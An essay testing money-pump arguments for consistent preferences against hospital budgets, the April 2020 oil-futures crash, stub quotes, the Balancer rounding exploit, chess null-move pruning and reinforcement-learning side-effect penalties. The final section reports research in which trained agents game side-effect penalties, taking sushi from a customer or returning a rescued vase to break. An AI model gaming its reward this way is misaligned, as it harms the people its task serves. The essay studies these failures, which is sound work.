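In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses a hospital budget to argue for consistency. The hospital administrator, Robert, comes from a psychology experiment in which most subjects were angry with him just for considering whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. Yudkowsky gives Robert $100 million and a list of things to spend it on. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and the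 transplant saves one. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and puts no value on money for its own sake.

Suppose the last $1 million a hospital administrator spends in one ward saves one life, while another $1 million in a second ward would save two. He can save an extra life by moving the money, so he isn't yet saving as many as he could. Yudkowsky concludes that an administrator who saves as many lives as possible must act as if he put a single price on a life, funding whatever costs less per life and rejecting whatever costs more.

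The comparison has to be between the next programmes the two wards could fund or cut, because a ward that has saved lives cheaply so far may have no cheap programmes left to fund. Programmes also come in fixed sizes. If Robert has $4 million left and the most efficient remaining programme costs $5 million, he may be right to fund a less efficient one.

This argument does not depend on an exploiter or a series of offers, and Robert cannot avoid it by refusing to trade, because keeping the cash saves nobody. But it proves less than a money pump is meant to prove. Robert already ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved, so his preferences are complete and contain no cycles. The argument shows how he should spend money given those preferences, but it gives no reason to think that someone with cyclic preferences is irrational.

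Yudkowsky then lets Robert value children and old people differently, so there is no longer a single number to maximise. To show that inconsistent exchange rates still cause losses, he switches to Alice, who trades fruit. She starts with eight apples and an orange, makes three trades at inconsistent rates, and ends with five apples and an orange. Yudkowsky notes that she would have done better to make no trades. Alice therefore has a null action, declining to trade, that loses her nothing. The fruit example is easier to follow than the hospital one, but it allows the reply that the hospital example seemed to rule out, that an agent can avoid such losses by refusing to trade.

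### What the same money could buy

Real spending on saving lives is very uneven. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

Tengs and John Graham then took the 185 measures for which they had national figures and asked what the same money could have achieved. According to the summary Tengs wrote for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank, those measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. They put the gain in lives at 60,200 a year.

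Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, replies that much of this money did not exist. The study included 90 environmental measures, and the Environmental Protection Agency never implemented 79 of them. But Tengs said the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly implemented. Tengs suggested that some firms might have adopted the measures anyway. Heinzerling finds this implausible, since the measures were expensive and most of the benefits would have gone to other people. She seems to be right, which makes the national total unreliable.

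Some of the individual comparisons are harder to dismiss. By NCPA's figures, controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants costs $5.4 million per year of life saved, and the controls are fully in place. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease costs $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them go unscreened. Moving $45,000 from these controls to the screening would add 192 years of life.

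But such a gap does not show that anyone has inconsistent preferences. Heinzerling also complains that the study ignored every benefit except deaths averted, and a regulator who pays more per life for clean air may be paying for other benefits too. No one person controls the $21.4 billion, which includes private as well as public spending, and money that a factory spends on filters was never available to a clinic. Each person making these decisions could be consistent and the total would still be wasteful.

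### Leaving the money unspent

If the hospital lets Robert carry money over, he can leave the $100 million in the bank. This is a null action, but he then saves none of the patients the money could have saved this year. If he has to return whatever is left at the end of the year, he is forced to allocate the money and can decide only where it goes. Either way, a badly divided budget saves more lives than an unspent one, so he can't avoid the loss by holding on to the cash.

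Robert divides his budget all at once, picking one division from all those he can afford. This is not a sequence of exchanges, because he never swaps one holding for another and then back again. Even cyclic preferences need not settle which division he picks, as Levy points out for the professor's three posts. He can still waste money in a single choice. When Lanier and colleagues treat all of a household's purchases as "one giant purchasing occasion", they get the same wasted sum as when they count the purchases separately. Finding waste in a household's receipts therefore does not show that a sequence of exchanges caused it.

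Annual budgets do form a sequence. Suppose that in the first year Robert gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and in the second year he gives up saving two children to save four old people. (Yudkowsky uses the same two exchange rates.) Over the two years he saves as many children as he would have under the original division, but four fewer old people. He could have avoided this by repeating the original division in both years, which is a form of renewal and was open to him even if he was not allowed to keep the money.

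## Oil contracts that expire

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something at a set place and later date, for a price agreed now. The main American oil contract is for 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate crude, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, where many pipelines meet. There is a separate contract for each month. The buyer puts down a deposit rather than the full price, and gains or loses money as the contract's price moves. Someone who buys at $20 a barrel and sells at $22 makes $2,000 without taking delivery of any oil.

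According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020), only about 1% of WTI crude oil futures end in delivery. A buyer who doesn't want the oil has to sell the contract before it expires. If she still wants to profit from a rise in the oil price, she can *roll*, which means selling the expiring contract and buying one for a later month.

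Until the last day of trading, a trader who has bought oil futures has a null action, because she can keep her contracts and accept the risk that their price will move. After that, doing nothing commits her to collecting 1,000 barrels per contract and finding somewhere to store them. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Futures Prices Turn Negative* (2020) notes that holders who fail to take delivery face "large fines, penalties, and fees".

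### 20 April 2020

The contract for May 2020 expired on Tuesday 21 April. On the Monday it settled below zero, for the first time since trading in these futures began in 1983. (The settlement price is the exchange's official price for the day.)

| Price per barrel | May contract | June contract | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 April | $18.27 | $25.03 | $6.76 |
| Monday 20 April | −$37.63 | $20.43 | $58.06 |
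| Tuesday 21 April | $10.01 | $11.57 | $1.56 |

A holder who sold one May contract at Monday's settlement price had to pay $37,630 to get rid of it, and had lost $55,900 since Friday.

The fullest official account is *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), an interim staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. When Monday's session opened, traders still held 108,593 May contracts, about 69% more than usual the day before expiry. Non-commercial traders, broadly those outside the oil business, had bought 54% of them, and almost all of these buyers had to sell or roll. By Tuesday's close only 2,427 contracts were left, and the large traders still due to receive oil were all commercial producers.

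The contracts open on Monday morning represented 108.6 million barrels. The tanks at Cushing can hold 76 million barrels, and they already held 58 million. The U.S. Energy Information Administration says other firms may already have leased much of the remaining space, so a financial trader without storage already arranged would have had to pay far more than usual for it, and might not have found any.

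Many sellers had also agreed to sell before they knew the price. The exchange offers an order called "trade at settlement", which fixes the price within 10 cents of the settlement price. Traders made such deals for 48,871 May contracts before 2 p.m. on Monday. The price first fell below zero at 2:08 p.m., and the sellers sold at roughly −$37.63 a barrel. By then they could get out of the deal only by making another trade.

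CFTC staff describe several conditions that came together that day. The pandemic had cut demand for oil while producers kept pumping, and storage was running out. An unusually large number of contracts were still open, and few traders were bidding for them. The average number of contracts traders offered to buy at the best price had fallen from eight to four in a week. The exchange automatically halts trading for two minutes after a sharp move. It halted the May contract more than 30 times, but the price kept falling.

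But the staff say in a footnote that they have not identified a root cause, and they did not examine whether anyone manipulated the price. Dan Berkovitz, one of the agency's commissioners, called the report "incomplete and inadequate" on the day it came out. In his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020), he complained that it fails to determine why the price plunged. Scarce storage is probably part of the reason, but it can hardly be all of it, because the price was back at $10 a day later and Cushing can't have gained much room overnight.

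### Selling at 20 and buying at 25

Rolling is a form of renewal for someone who only wants to follow the price of oil, but not for a refinery that needs the oil in May. The later contract often costs more than the expiring one, which makes rolling look like a loss.

Suppose a fund has $20 million in cash and holds contracts for a million barrels of oil at $20 each. It sells them and buys contracts for the next month at $25 a barrel. Its $20 million now covers only 800,000 barrels, but those barrels are worth $20 million at the new price, and the fund still has all its cash apart from trading costs. If the price of its contracts rises by 1%, it still makes $200,000. Bessembinder (2018), in *The "Roll Yield" Myth*, points out more generally that no investor ever pays or receives the difference between the two prices.

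The fund loses money only if the new contract's price falls while the fund holds it. If oil is still selling for $20 when that contract expires, the contract's price will have fallen from $25 to $20 and the fund will have lost $4 million. Someone who had bought real oil at $20 would have avoided that loss but paid for a month's storage. The two costs tend to match because if storage cost much less than $5 a barrel, traders with tanks could profit by buying oil now and selling it forward at $25, and they would keep doing so until the gap narrowed.

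Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2014), in *Predatory or Sunshine Trading?*, use this to explain the poor record of the United States Oil Fund, the largest fund of this type. From its launch in April 2006 to the end of 2013, the fund's shares fell by 48% while the price of the nearest oil contract rose by 43%. Over the period they studied after the launch, the price of oil rose by an average of 4.7% a year, but storing it cost about 12.4% a year. The typical owner of stored oil therefore lost 7.6% a year, nearly as much as the fund's 8.4%.

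The same reasoning applies to April 2020. Monday's gap was $58.06, but that wasn't the price of rolling. By the end of Monday, a holder who had rolled at Friday's prices had lost $4.60 a barrel on her June contract, while one who waited and rolled at Monday's prices had lost $55.90 on her May contract. Waiting therefore cost $51.30 a barrel, which is how much the gap widened between the two days.

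### Trading ahead of the funds

Large funds publish the dates on which they will roll. Frenk and Turbeville, of the non-profit Better Markets, told the CFTC that funds following the most popular commodity index, the S&P Goldman Sachs Commodity Index, roll between the fifth and ninth business days of each month. Other traders can therefore sell the expiring contract and buy the next one a few days before the funds do, then reverse both trades when the funds' trading pushes the prices apart.

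Mou (2011), in *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment*, tested two strategies for profiting from this "Goldman roll". Between January 2000 and March 2010, the strategies had Sharpe ratios of up to 4.4. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. Investors usually consider 1 good.) He estimates that the roll's price effects cost index investors 3.6% a year. The strategies earned more when the funds were large relative to the market, and less when more traders competed to profit from the roll.

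Bessembinder and colleagues dispute that traders prey on funds in this way, at least in oil. They examined the United States Oil Fund's twelve monthly rolls from March 2008 to February 2009, using records that identify individual trading accounts. The rolls were large, and in the last one the fund sold nearly 68,000 contracts, 13% of that day's trading. Yet the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower on roll days than on other days, and traders offered to deal in larger quantities. Some traders sold the expiring contract the day before the roll, but they bought it back on the day of the roll and afterwards, when the fund needed buyers. In the researchers' model, this spreads out the selling and gets the fund a better price.

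They still found that each roll cost the fund about 0.25%, or 3% a year. That isn't far from Mou's figure, although his covers a wider range of commodities. They disagree with Mou mainly about the reason for the cost. Mou attributes it to other traders profiting from a predictable customer, while Bessembinder and colleagues see it as a normal charge for trading a very large quantity in a short time. Their account-level evidence makes their explanation more convincing for oil, but it covers only one year and one fund.

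The cost may have since disappeared. In *The order flow cost of index rolling in commodity futures markets*, Irwin, Sanders and Yan (2023) found that rolling moved prices in a wide range of commodities from 1991 to 2011, but not from 2012 to 2019. They think the main reason is electronic trading, which brought in many more traders willing to take the other side.

Even on Mou's reading, the funds were not caught in a money pump. Other traders knew what the funds would do, which is one of Bales's conditions for exploitation, but they knew it from a published timetable. A fund with consistent preferences and the same timetable would have paid just as much. A fund could reduce the cost by changing its timetable, and after February 2009 the United States Oil Fund began to spread each roll over four days.

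### What a deadline leaves out

The losses of 20 April didn't depend on anyone's preferences either. A holder who sold at Monday's settlement price lost $55,900 per contract after Friday's close, whether their preferences were consistent or cyclic. The traders on the other side of those contracts gained the same amount, regardless of their own preferences.

With hindsight, selling on Friday would have been a much cheaper way to end up without a contract. But a holder who didn't sell then had made a bad forecast, and consistent preferences don't improve anyone's forecasts. Any one holder could also have left earlier. Large non-commercial traders had closed 88% of their bought positions between the start of April and that Monday morning, and the exchange had been issuing notices about possible negative prices since 3 April. The holders could not all have counted on Friday's price, though, because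 each needed a buyer.

A deadline can weaken the money-pump argument, even though it stops people from keeping what they hold. Suppose a trader holds a crude oil contract and prefers crude to gasoline, gasoline to heating oil, and heating oil to crude. A broker tries the Upfront Money Pump on her. He asks for a small fee to let her keep the crude. If she refuses, he will offer gasoline for it, and if she refuses again, he will offer heating oil. She pays the fee. This counts against her preferences because she could have refused all three offers and kept the crude without paying.

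Suppose that the crude contract expires just after the third offer, and that paying the fee is the only way to renew it. If she refuses everything, she gets 1,000 barrels and has nowhere to store them. She reasons backwards as before and pays the fee. But a trader who ranks crude first, gasoline second and heating oil third would now pay it too, although he would have refused if the contract had no end date. The fee is no longer wasted, because the deadline has removed the option of keeping the crude for free.

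Her preferences make a difference only if a cheaper way of ending up with crude remains available. In the real market one usually does, since anyone can roll into the next month, so her situation is the same as in the shop with renewals. If switching to the fuel she likes better costs 2 cents a barrel more than rolling, three switches return her to crude and cost $60 more per contract than three rolls.

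But the deadline has very little effect here, since she could have made the same three switches on any three days of the year. It only forces her to choose, which matters if she would otherwise have left her holdings alone out of habit. A fund with a standing rule to roll into the same commodity never faces the choice.

A deadline can also hurt an agent with cyclic preferences who makes no swaps and just waits. Suppose a trader can sell a contract for $20 on Monday, $19 on Tuesday or $18 on Wednesday, when it expires, and she knows these prices in advance. She would give up a dollar to hold the contract for one more day, but not two dollars to hold it for two more days. So she prefers Tuesday to Monday, Wednesday to Tuesday, and Monday to Wednesday. If she thinks only one day ahead, she waits twice and sells for $18, though she would rather have sold on Monday. A trader with consistent preferences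 over the three days, who knew the prices and planned ahead, would not end up with a sale she liked less than one she had passed up.

The cyclic trader can avoid this loss through foresight, as the candidate in the dean's office did. On Monday she can see that she would choose to wait on Tuesday, so she is choosing between $20 now and $18 on Wednesday, and she sells. The deadline helps because it gives her a last day to reason back from.

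The CFTC figures are totals for groups of traders, so they can't show whether anybody held on to a May contract for this kind of reason. A trader with consistent preferences who expected the price to recover would also have waited, and would have been right to wait past Monday afternoon, because the contract settled at $10.01 on Tuesday.

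## Market makers and automated pools that must accept trades

A market maker is a dealer that stands ready both to buy and to sell the same thing, and the customer decides which. It has less choice than the holder of an expiring oil contract, who has to act by a certain day but picks the moment and decides whether to sell or roll. The American statute on stock exchanges, which the legal blog SEC Actions quotes, defines a market maker as a dealer who holds himself out as "willing to buy and sell" a security on a regular or continuous basis.

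Exchanges typically require registered market makers to post two prices throughout the trading day, a bid at which they will buy and an offer at which they will sell. They earn the gap between the two. If a market maker bids $49.95 for a share and offers it at $50.05, a customer who buys one and sells it back loses 10 cents. Having to trade with everyone therefore doesn't by itself make a market maker exploitable. It can lose money when its prices are out of date, because better-informed customers will then trade only on the side that favors them. At such times a market maker would rather not quote at all, and until 2010 American market makers could come close to that by posting prices so far from the market that nobody was likely to accept them.

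### Quotes that nobody was meant to accept

A *stub quote* is an offer to trade at a price so far from the market that the dealer posting it doesn't expect to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates American stock markets, gives the examples of an order to buy at a penny and an offer to sell at $100,000. Market makers posted such quotes to comply in name with their duty when they did not want to trade. Ordinarily a sell order meets a better bid before it reaches a penny, so the market maker's holdings don't change.

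On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes, briefly erasing $862 billion in value, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). Most trading stayed fairly orderly, with more than 98% of the shares traded between 2.40 and 3 p.m. changing hands within 10% of their 2.40 prices, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report. But in some securities no real buyers were left, and orders to sell at the best available price were filled at the stub quotes. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000.

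According to an SEC order, the exchanges later cancelled many trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the fall, and a significant share of the cancelled trades were against stub quotes. Exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share, were the most affected. They made up 227 of the 326 affected securities in preliminary SEC figures. About 27% of all such funds had cancelled trades, most of them at stub quotes.

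The market makers did not lose from these trades. A dealer gains by paying a penny for a share that sold for $40 a few minutes earlier, or by selling it for $100,000. The dealers' customers bore the loss until the exchanges cancelled the trades. A stub quote therefore protected the dealer even when somebody accepted it, but it did not give sellers a buyer at a realistic price when they needed one.

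Rules that took effect on 6 December 2010 require each market maker to keep its quotes within a set distance of the best bid and offer on any exchange.

| Stocks and times | Furthest a new quote may be from the best price |
|---|---|
| Stocks covered by automatic trading pauses | 8% |
| The same stocks before 9.45 a.m. and after 3.35 p.m., when the pauses do not apply | 20% |
| Exchange-listed stocks outside the pause scheme | 30% |

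A quote may drift another 1.5% away before the market maker has to replace it. The trading pauses were also new. Under rules the SEC had approved that June, exchanges pause trading in a stock if its price moves 10% in five minutes. Regulators thus replaced the market maker's private option not to trade with a public pause that applies to everyone at once. They also allowed market makers to quote further from the market price wherever the exchange would not pause trading.

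Suppose the best bid for a stock in the first row is $50. A market maker must now bid at least $46, allowing for drift, and may have to buy at that price as the stock falls to $40. It can no longer avoid such purchases by bidding a penny. But a consistent market maker would lose just as much on those shares, and a firm that finds the duty too expensive does not have to register as a market maker.

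The duty to quote prices does little harm to a market maker with cyclic preferences. For example, a market maker might deal in three shares, A, B and C, all trading at about $50, and be willing to pay a little extra to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It must post prices for all three, but they need not be the worst prices it would accept. If it sells A at its offer of $50.05 and buys C at its bid of $49.95, it gets the share it prefers and 10 cents as well. Three such swaps bring it back to A with 30 cents more. It can lose money going round the cycle if it becomes impatient and buys C at another dealer's offer, but the duty to quote doesn't require this.

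### Swaps by formula

An automated pool is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. It holds tokens that people have deposited, and anyone can send it one kind of token and receive another in return. The program calculates the amount from a formula, so it cannot set its prices as it goes along, and it cannot refuse a trade because it comes at a bad time.

One common formula requires the product of the two token amounts to stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, so the product is 10,000. If a trader pays in 10 A, the pool has 110 A and must keep 10,000/110, or 90.91 B, so it pays out the other 9.09 B. The trader then decides to reverse the trade.

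| Step | Trader pays | Trader receives | Pool's A | Pool's B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Swap | 10 A | 9.09 B | 110 | 90.91 | 10,000 |
| Reversal | 9.09 B | 10 A | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The trader makes no profit on the round trip, and in practice he loses, because pools charge fees. If the pool sets aside 1% of whatever he pays in, he gets back 9.81 A instead of 10.

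Splitting a trade doesn't help a trader either. If he swaps 20 A at once, he receives 16.67 B. If he swaps 10 A twice, he receives 9.09 B and then 7.58 B, for the same total. What he pays and receives in total depends only on the pool's holdings at the start and end, a property called *path independence*.

Designers want path independence because a pool without it can be emptied. Suppose a pool uses a simpler rule, pricing each swap at the ratio of its holdings just beforehand. If it holds 100 each of tokens A and B, a trader can swap 10 A for 10 B. The pool then holds 110 A and 90 B, so each B is worth 1.22 A, and the trader can swap his 10 B back for 12.22 A. He has gained 2.22 A and can repeat the two swaps. A human dealer would soon notice and stop, but the pool has to accept the next swap. Path independence also saves honest traders from searching for the cheapest way to divide an order,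 and the program can calculate a price without a record of past trades.

The product formula works like a ranking of everything the pool could hold, in which a higher product is better and equal products are equally good. The program accepts any swap that keeps the product the same or raises it, and rejects any that would lower it. So no series of swaps can take the pool from 100 A and 100 B to 99 A and 100 B, because the product would fall from 10,000 to 9,900. A third token doesn't change this. If a pool holds 100 each of A, B and C and keeps the product of all three constant, a trader can swap 10 A for 9.09 B, those for 9.09 C, and those for exactly 10 A.

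A pool can face an endless series of swaps it cannot decline without its preferences causing any loss. It doesn't need foresight, unlike the consistent agent in the shop without renewal, because it never has to accept a holding that its formula ranks below its current one.

### Losing to traders who know more

Consistency doesn't protect the pool from out-of-date prices. Suppose A and B are both worth $1, and then news raises the price of A to $1.21 everywhere else. The pool still sells its first few A at about one B each. Traders buy A from it until its price for A also reaches $1.21, when it holds 90.91 A and 110 B. They have paid 10 B, worth $10, for 9.09 A, worth $11. The pool's tokens are now worth $220, but they would have been worth $221 without the trades.

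Then the price of A falls back to $1. Traders return 9.09 A and take 10 B, which earns them another 91 cents. The pool again holds 100 of each token, and the traders are $1.91 better off.

Someone who had made the pool's two trades at market prices would have sold 9.09 A for $11 and bought them back for $9.09, ending $1.91 ahead of the pool. That difference is the pool's *loss-versus-rebalancing*. The more obvious comparison, with an owner who keeps 100 of each token, doesn't show this loss because the two holdings are worth the same once the price has returned to $1.

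This resembles a money pump in that the pool returns to its original holding while somebody else gets richer. But the pool has lost none of that holding. It has missed a profit that it could have made only by knowing the market price, and its ranking of holdings was consistent throughout. Depositors accept the missed profit in return for fees, which may or may not cover it. They can also stop taking part by withdrawing their tokens, an option the program doesn't have.

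### A rounding error at Balancer

All this assumes that the program calculates exactly. On 3 November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from pools belonging to Balancer, a project with pools on several blockchains. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) counts nine networks. CertiK, a security firm, puts the loss at about $113 million for Balancer itself, plus $3.8 million for Beets and $12.4 million for BEX, two projects that used versions of the same code. Frozen and returned funds later reduced the total to about $96 million, by CertiK's count. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the amount recovered higher, at about $45 million.

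Early reports disagreed about the cause of the Balancer hack. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* relayed one analysis that attributed it to a faulty check on who may withdraw money. Balancer's own preliminary report attributed it to rounding, as did Certora's *breaking down the balancer hack* and BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025), so the faulty-check explanation was probably wrong.

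The attackers hit Composable Stable pools, which hold tokens whose relative prices should barely move. To compare the tokens, the program multiplies each amount by a scaling factor. According to ForkLog's summary of Balancer's report, the error occurred in swaps where the trader specifies the amount to take out. When the scaling factor was not a whole number, the program rounded the result down. These small errors added up, and a trader could also temporarily push the pool's balances below the level at which such errors are harmless.

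A much simpler pool shows how rounding can be worth money. Suppose it swaps A for B at a fixed rate of 1.1 B per A and handles only whole units.

| Trader's order | Correct price | Price after rounding down |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 9 A, ten times over | 99 B | 90 B |
| Sells 90 A in one swap | 99 B | 99 B |

Each purchase should cost 9.9 B, but the program rounds down and charges 9 B. The trader buys 90 A in ten purchases for 90 B, sells them back for 99 B, and keeps 9 B. The pool ends with the same amount of A and 9 fewer B. Buying all 90 A at once would have cost 99 B, so the rounding breaks path independence. If the program had rounded up instead, the trader would have paid 100 B and lost 1 B.

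The undercharge matters more when swaps are small. Someone who buys 9,000,009 A in one swap avoids paying 0.9 B, which is negligible on a bill of 9.9 million. On a purchase of nine units, the same 0.9 is 9% of the price. This is why it helped the attackers to run the balances down first. In Balancer's case, the errors then distorted the price of the pool's own shares, which also traded in the pool. Balancer's central program, the Vault, accepts swaps in batches, so a trader can submit a long series at once.

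Balancer's developers had noticed the rounding. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, point to a comment in the code that describes its impact as "expected to be minimal". Trail of Bits had raised a rounding problem in 2021 and listed its severity as undetermined. Programmers have long followed the rule that rounding should favour the pool, but Trail of Bits now considers it too simple to catch every case.

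### Which pools could stop

Some of Balancer's pools had an emergency pause, which stops all swaps but still lets depositors withdraw their tokens. A pause therefore gives a pool a null action. Whether anyone could use it in November 2025 depended on the pool's age and version.

| Part of Balancer | Period in which someone could pause it | What happened in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original V2 Vault and weighted pools | First three months | Too late to pause; attackers did not target weighted pools |
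| Composable Stable pools, version 5 | First six months after launch of the program that creates them | Too late to pause; most of the damage fell here |
| Composable Stable pools, version 6 | Four years, until February 2028 | A monitoring system paused them automatically |
| V3 Vault | Four years | Attackers did not target V3 |

The short periods were deliberate. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* says that after three months V2 "becomes unstoppable", even for Balancer's own staff. People who deposit money in such a pool don't have to trust anyone to leave it running. Balancer began to reconsider after an earlier attack in 2023. Its *Payload PR*, the 2024 proposal that introduced the four-year period, argued that the ability to pause every affected pool would have prevented all the losses in that attack. But it also mentioned the danger that somebody might coerce the people in charge into pausing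 the pools and leaving them paused.

Comparing the two versions of the stable pools comes close to testing how much a null action protects a pool. Both versions faced the same attack in the same week, and the pools that could stop trading avoided the worst losses. The comparison is imperfect because the pools did not all hold the same tokens or the same amounts, and ForkLog reports only that version 6 avoided "extensive" depletion. A pause also can't reverse swaps that have already gone through. Hypernative, which runs the monitoring system, seems to have found the result persuasive, because it later asked Balancer for the power to pause V3 as well.

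When nobody could pause a pool, people tried other ways to stop the losses. The operators of Berachain, the blockchain on which BEX runs, halted the entire network. Elsewhere, friendly hackers took some of the money before the attackers could. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, count about $8 million from such rescues. Balancer, working with Certora, rescued roughly half of it from pools that the attackers had not yet reached. StakeWise, another project, handled a further $19.7 million separately.

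The depositors could have withdrawn at any time. But in the discussion of that proposal, one of its drafters expected that much of the rescued money would never be claimed, because the pools were so old. Being able to withdraw is of little use to owners who have stopped paying attention, and the pool will keep swapping their tokens.

### A pricing error as a preference

The attack looks like a money pump because the pools accepted every swap in the series and ended with fewer tokens and nothing in return. To meet a stricter definition, a pool must first have been able to walk away. A version 5 pool had no walk-away plan, so by Gustafsson's definition the attackers did not exploit it, even though they made a large profit. Version 6 had such a plan, but the monitoring system, not the pool, decided to use it.

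It is harder to tell whether the pool had inconsistent preferences or just made a mistake. The same doubt arises about people in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a LessWrong thread whose original poster asks why real money pumps are so hard to find when cyclic preferences are apparently common. Several of the suggested examples turn out not to be money pumps. One commenter mentions gamblers who keep losing because they think they can sense the future, and another replies that this looks less like money pumping than "having false beliefs".

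One could argue that the pool's error is a preference. If we infer preferences from trades, as economists do with supermarket receipts, the pool in the rounding example prefers 9 B to 9 A ten times in a row, and then prefers 90 A to 99 B. No consistent ranking of its holdings fits those swaps. We also can't defend the pool by saying that it really wanted something else, because a program has no wishes apart from its code.

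The pool's designers did want something else, though. They chose a formula that ranks holdings consistently, but the program miscalculated it. Once they knew about the flaw, nobody at Balancer wanted to keep it, and Certora found that V3 already rounded correctly. The candidate in the dean's office, by contrast, has made no mistake about the three contracts, and her preferences will stay the same if someone explains money pumps to her. This difference in how they respond to correct information is a good reason to call the pool's fault an error but not her preferences.

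The comment in the code complicates this a little, since it shows that the developers knowingly ignored small differences. Someone who doesn't care about any amount under a dollar can lose 99 cents any number of times, and we might well blame his preferences. But the developers did care about the total. They ignored the rounding because they wrongly expected it to stay small.

Bales's doubts about exploiters' knowledge and means carry little weight here, because anyone can study how a pool on a public blockchain will respond to each swap before making it, and anyone can buy the tokens needed to trade with it. The pool also can't learn from being exploited. A version 5 pool would accept the thousandth swap on the same terms as the first, whereas another commenter on the LessWrong thread suggests that people are hard to pump because they change their behaviour as soon as they are exploited.

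Yet the loss also supports Bales's view that exploiters have easier methods than preference cycles. Balancer's designers had given their pools a consistent ranking of holdings, as his opponents expect developers to do with advanced AI, but the attackers exploited an arithmetic error.

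## Game programs and driverless cars that must act at every step

An agent may have to act constantly without ever having to exchange anything. Chess programs and driverless cars seem to be the clearest examples of agents that have to keep acting. A chess program has to move whenever its turn comes, and the software that drives a car has to steer and brake many times a second. Unlike a Balancer pool, which does nothing until somebody sends it tokens, neither can keep things as they are by declining an offer, because nobody has made one.

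### Chess players cannot pass

A chess player may not skip a turn. This is usually no hardship, because some move nearly always improves the position. The exception is *zugzwang*, German for compulsion to move, in which every legal move makes things worse for the player whose turn it is. In one such endgame, each side has a king and one pawn, and the pawns block each other. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. Whoever has to move must leave their own pawn unguarded and lose it, so both players would pass indefinitely if the rules allowed it.

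Chess programs save work by searching some positions as if passing were legal. Suppose a program has found that Black can hold White to a one-pawn advantage. It then checks whether a different move for Black would give White more than that, in which case Black won't play it. Rather than search all of White's moves, the program has White pass and briefly searches Black's replies. If White is still more than a pawn ahead, a real move should do at least as well as passing, so the program drops the line.

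This shortcut is called null-move pruning. It assumes, as *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) puts it, that "doing nothing" would never be the best choice even if it were legal. In zugzwang it would be the best choice, so the program credits White with an advantage that depends on a pass White can't make. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) addresses this by having the program search the real moves, though less deeply, even when passing looks good enough. If the real moves turn out worse, the program has probably found a zugzwang and searches again. The paper reports that this method detects most zugzwangs and still builds a smaller search tree, on average, than the standard method.

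Telling the victim of a money pump to refuse every trade can be the same mistake, if she can't refuse. Zugzwang is not a money pump, though, because the player loses a pawn whatever she prefers and doesn't get back to the position she started from. She can leave the series only by resigning, which loses her the game.

Chess players sometimes make a round trip on purpose. If White would be better off with Black to move, and White's king has three neighbouring squares to use while Black's has only two, White can walk her king around the triangle and back to where it began. Black's king can't match this, so the same position comes up again with Black to move. White has exchanged one square for another three times and ended where she started, but she did it because she wanted to lose a turn. An observer who saw only the king's path might think she had cyclic preferences.

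### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who train programs by trial and error have to decide whether to include "do nothing" among the available actions. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes the standard loop for its library of training tasks, in which the program picks an action at every step until the episode ends. In one task, the program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* lists only two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right, both of fixed force, so the program cannot leave the cart alone. To keep the cart roughly where it is, the program has to alternate between left and right pushes, even though its goal stays the same.

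Other tasks do have a no-op, an action that does nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the program off for one step. They needed one because they wanted programs to do a job without needless damage, such as crossing a room without breaking a vase. At each step they subtract a penalty from the program's reward:

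reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

Here β sets how much side effects count. The baseline is supposed to be the world as it would be without the program's interference, but it was surprisingly hard to choose.

The simplest baseline is the world as the program first found it, but this gives the program a reason to stop other people from changing the world. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Two of the three penalties tested with this baseline led the program to take the dish off the belt, so nobody could eat it.

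A better baseline is the world as it would be if the program had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the program does not interfere. In another test, the program earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so the program is penalized at every step the vase is safe. Suppose the penalty is 3 points a step and 15 steps remain. The program loses 45 points if it leaves the vase in safety, but only 6 if it puts the vase back on the belt after two steps and lets it break. With this baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty made the program put the vase back, and a sixth did so some of the time.

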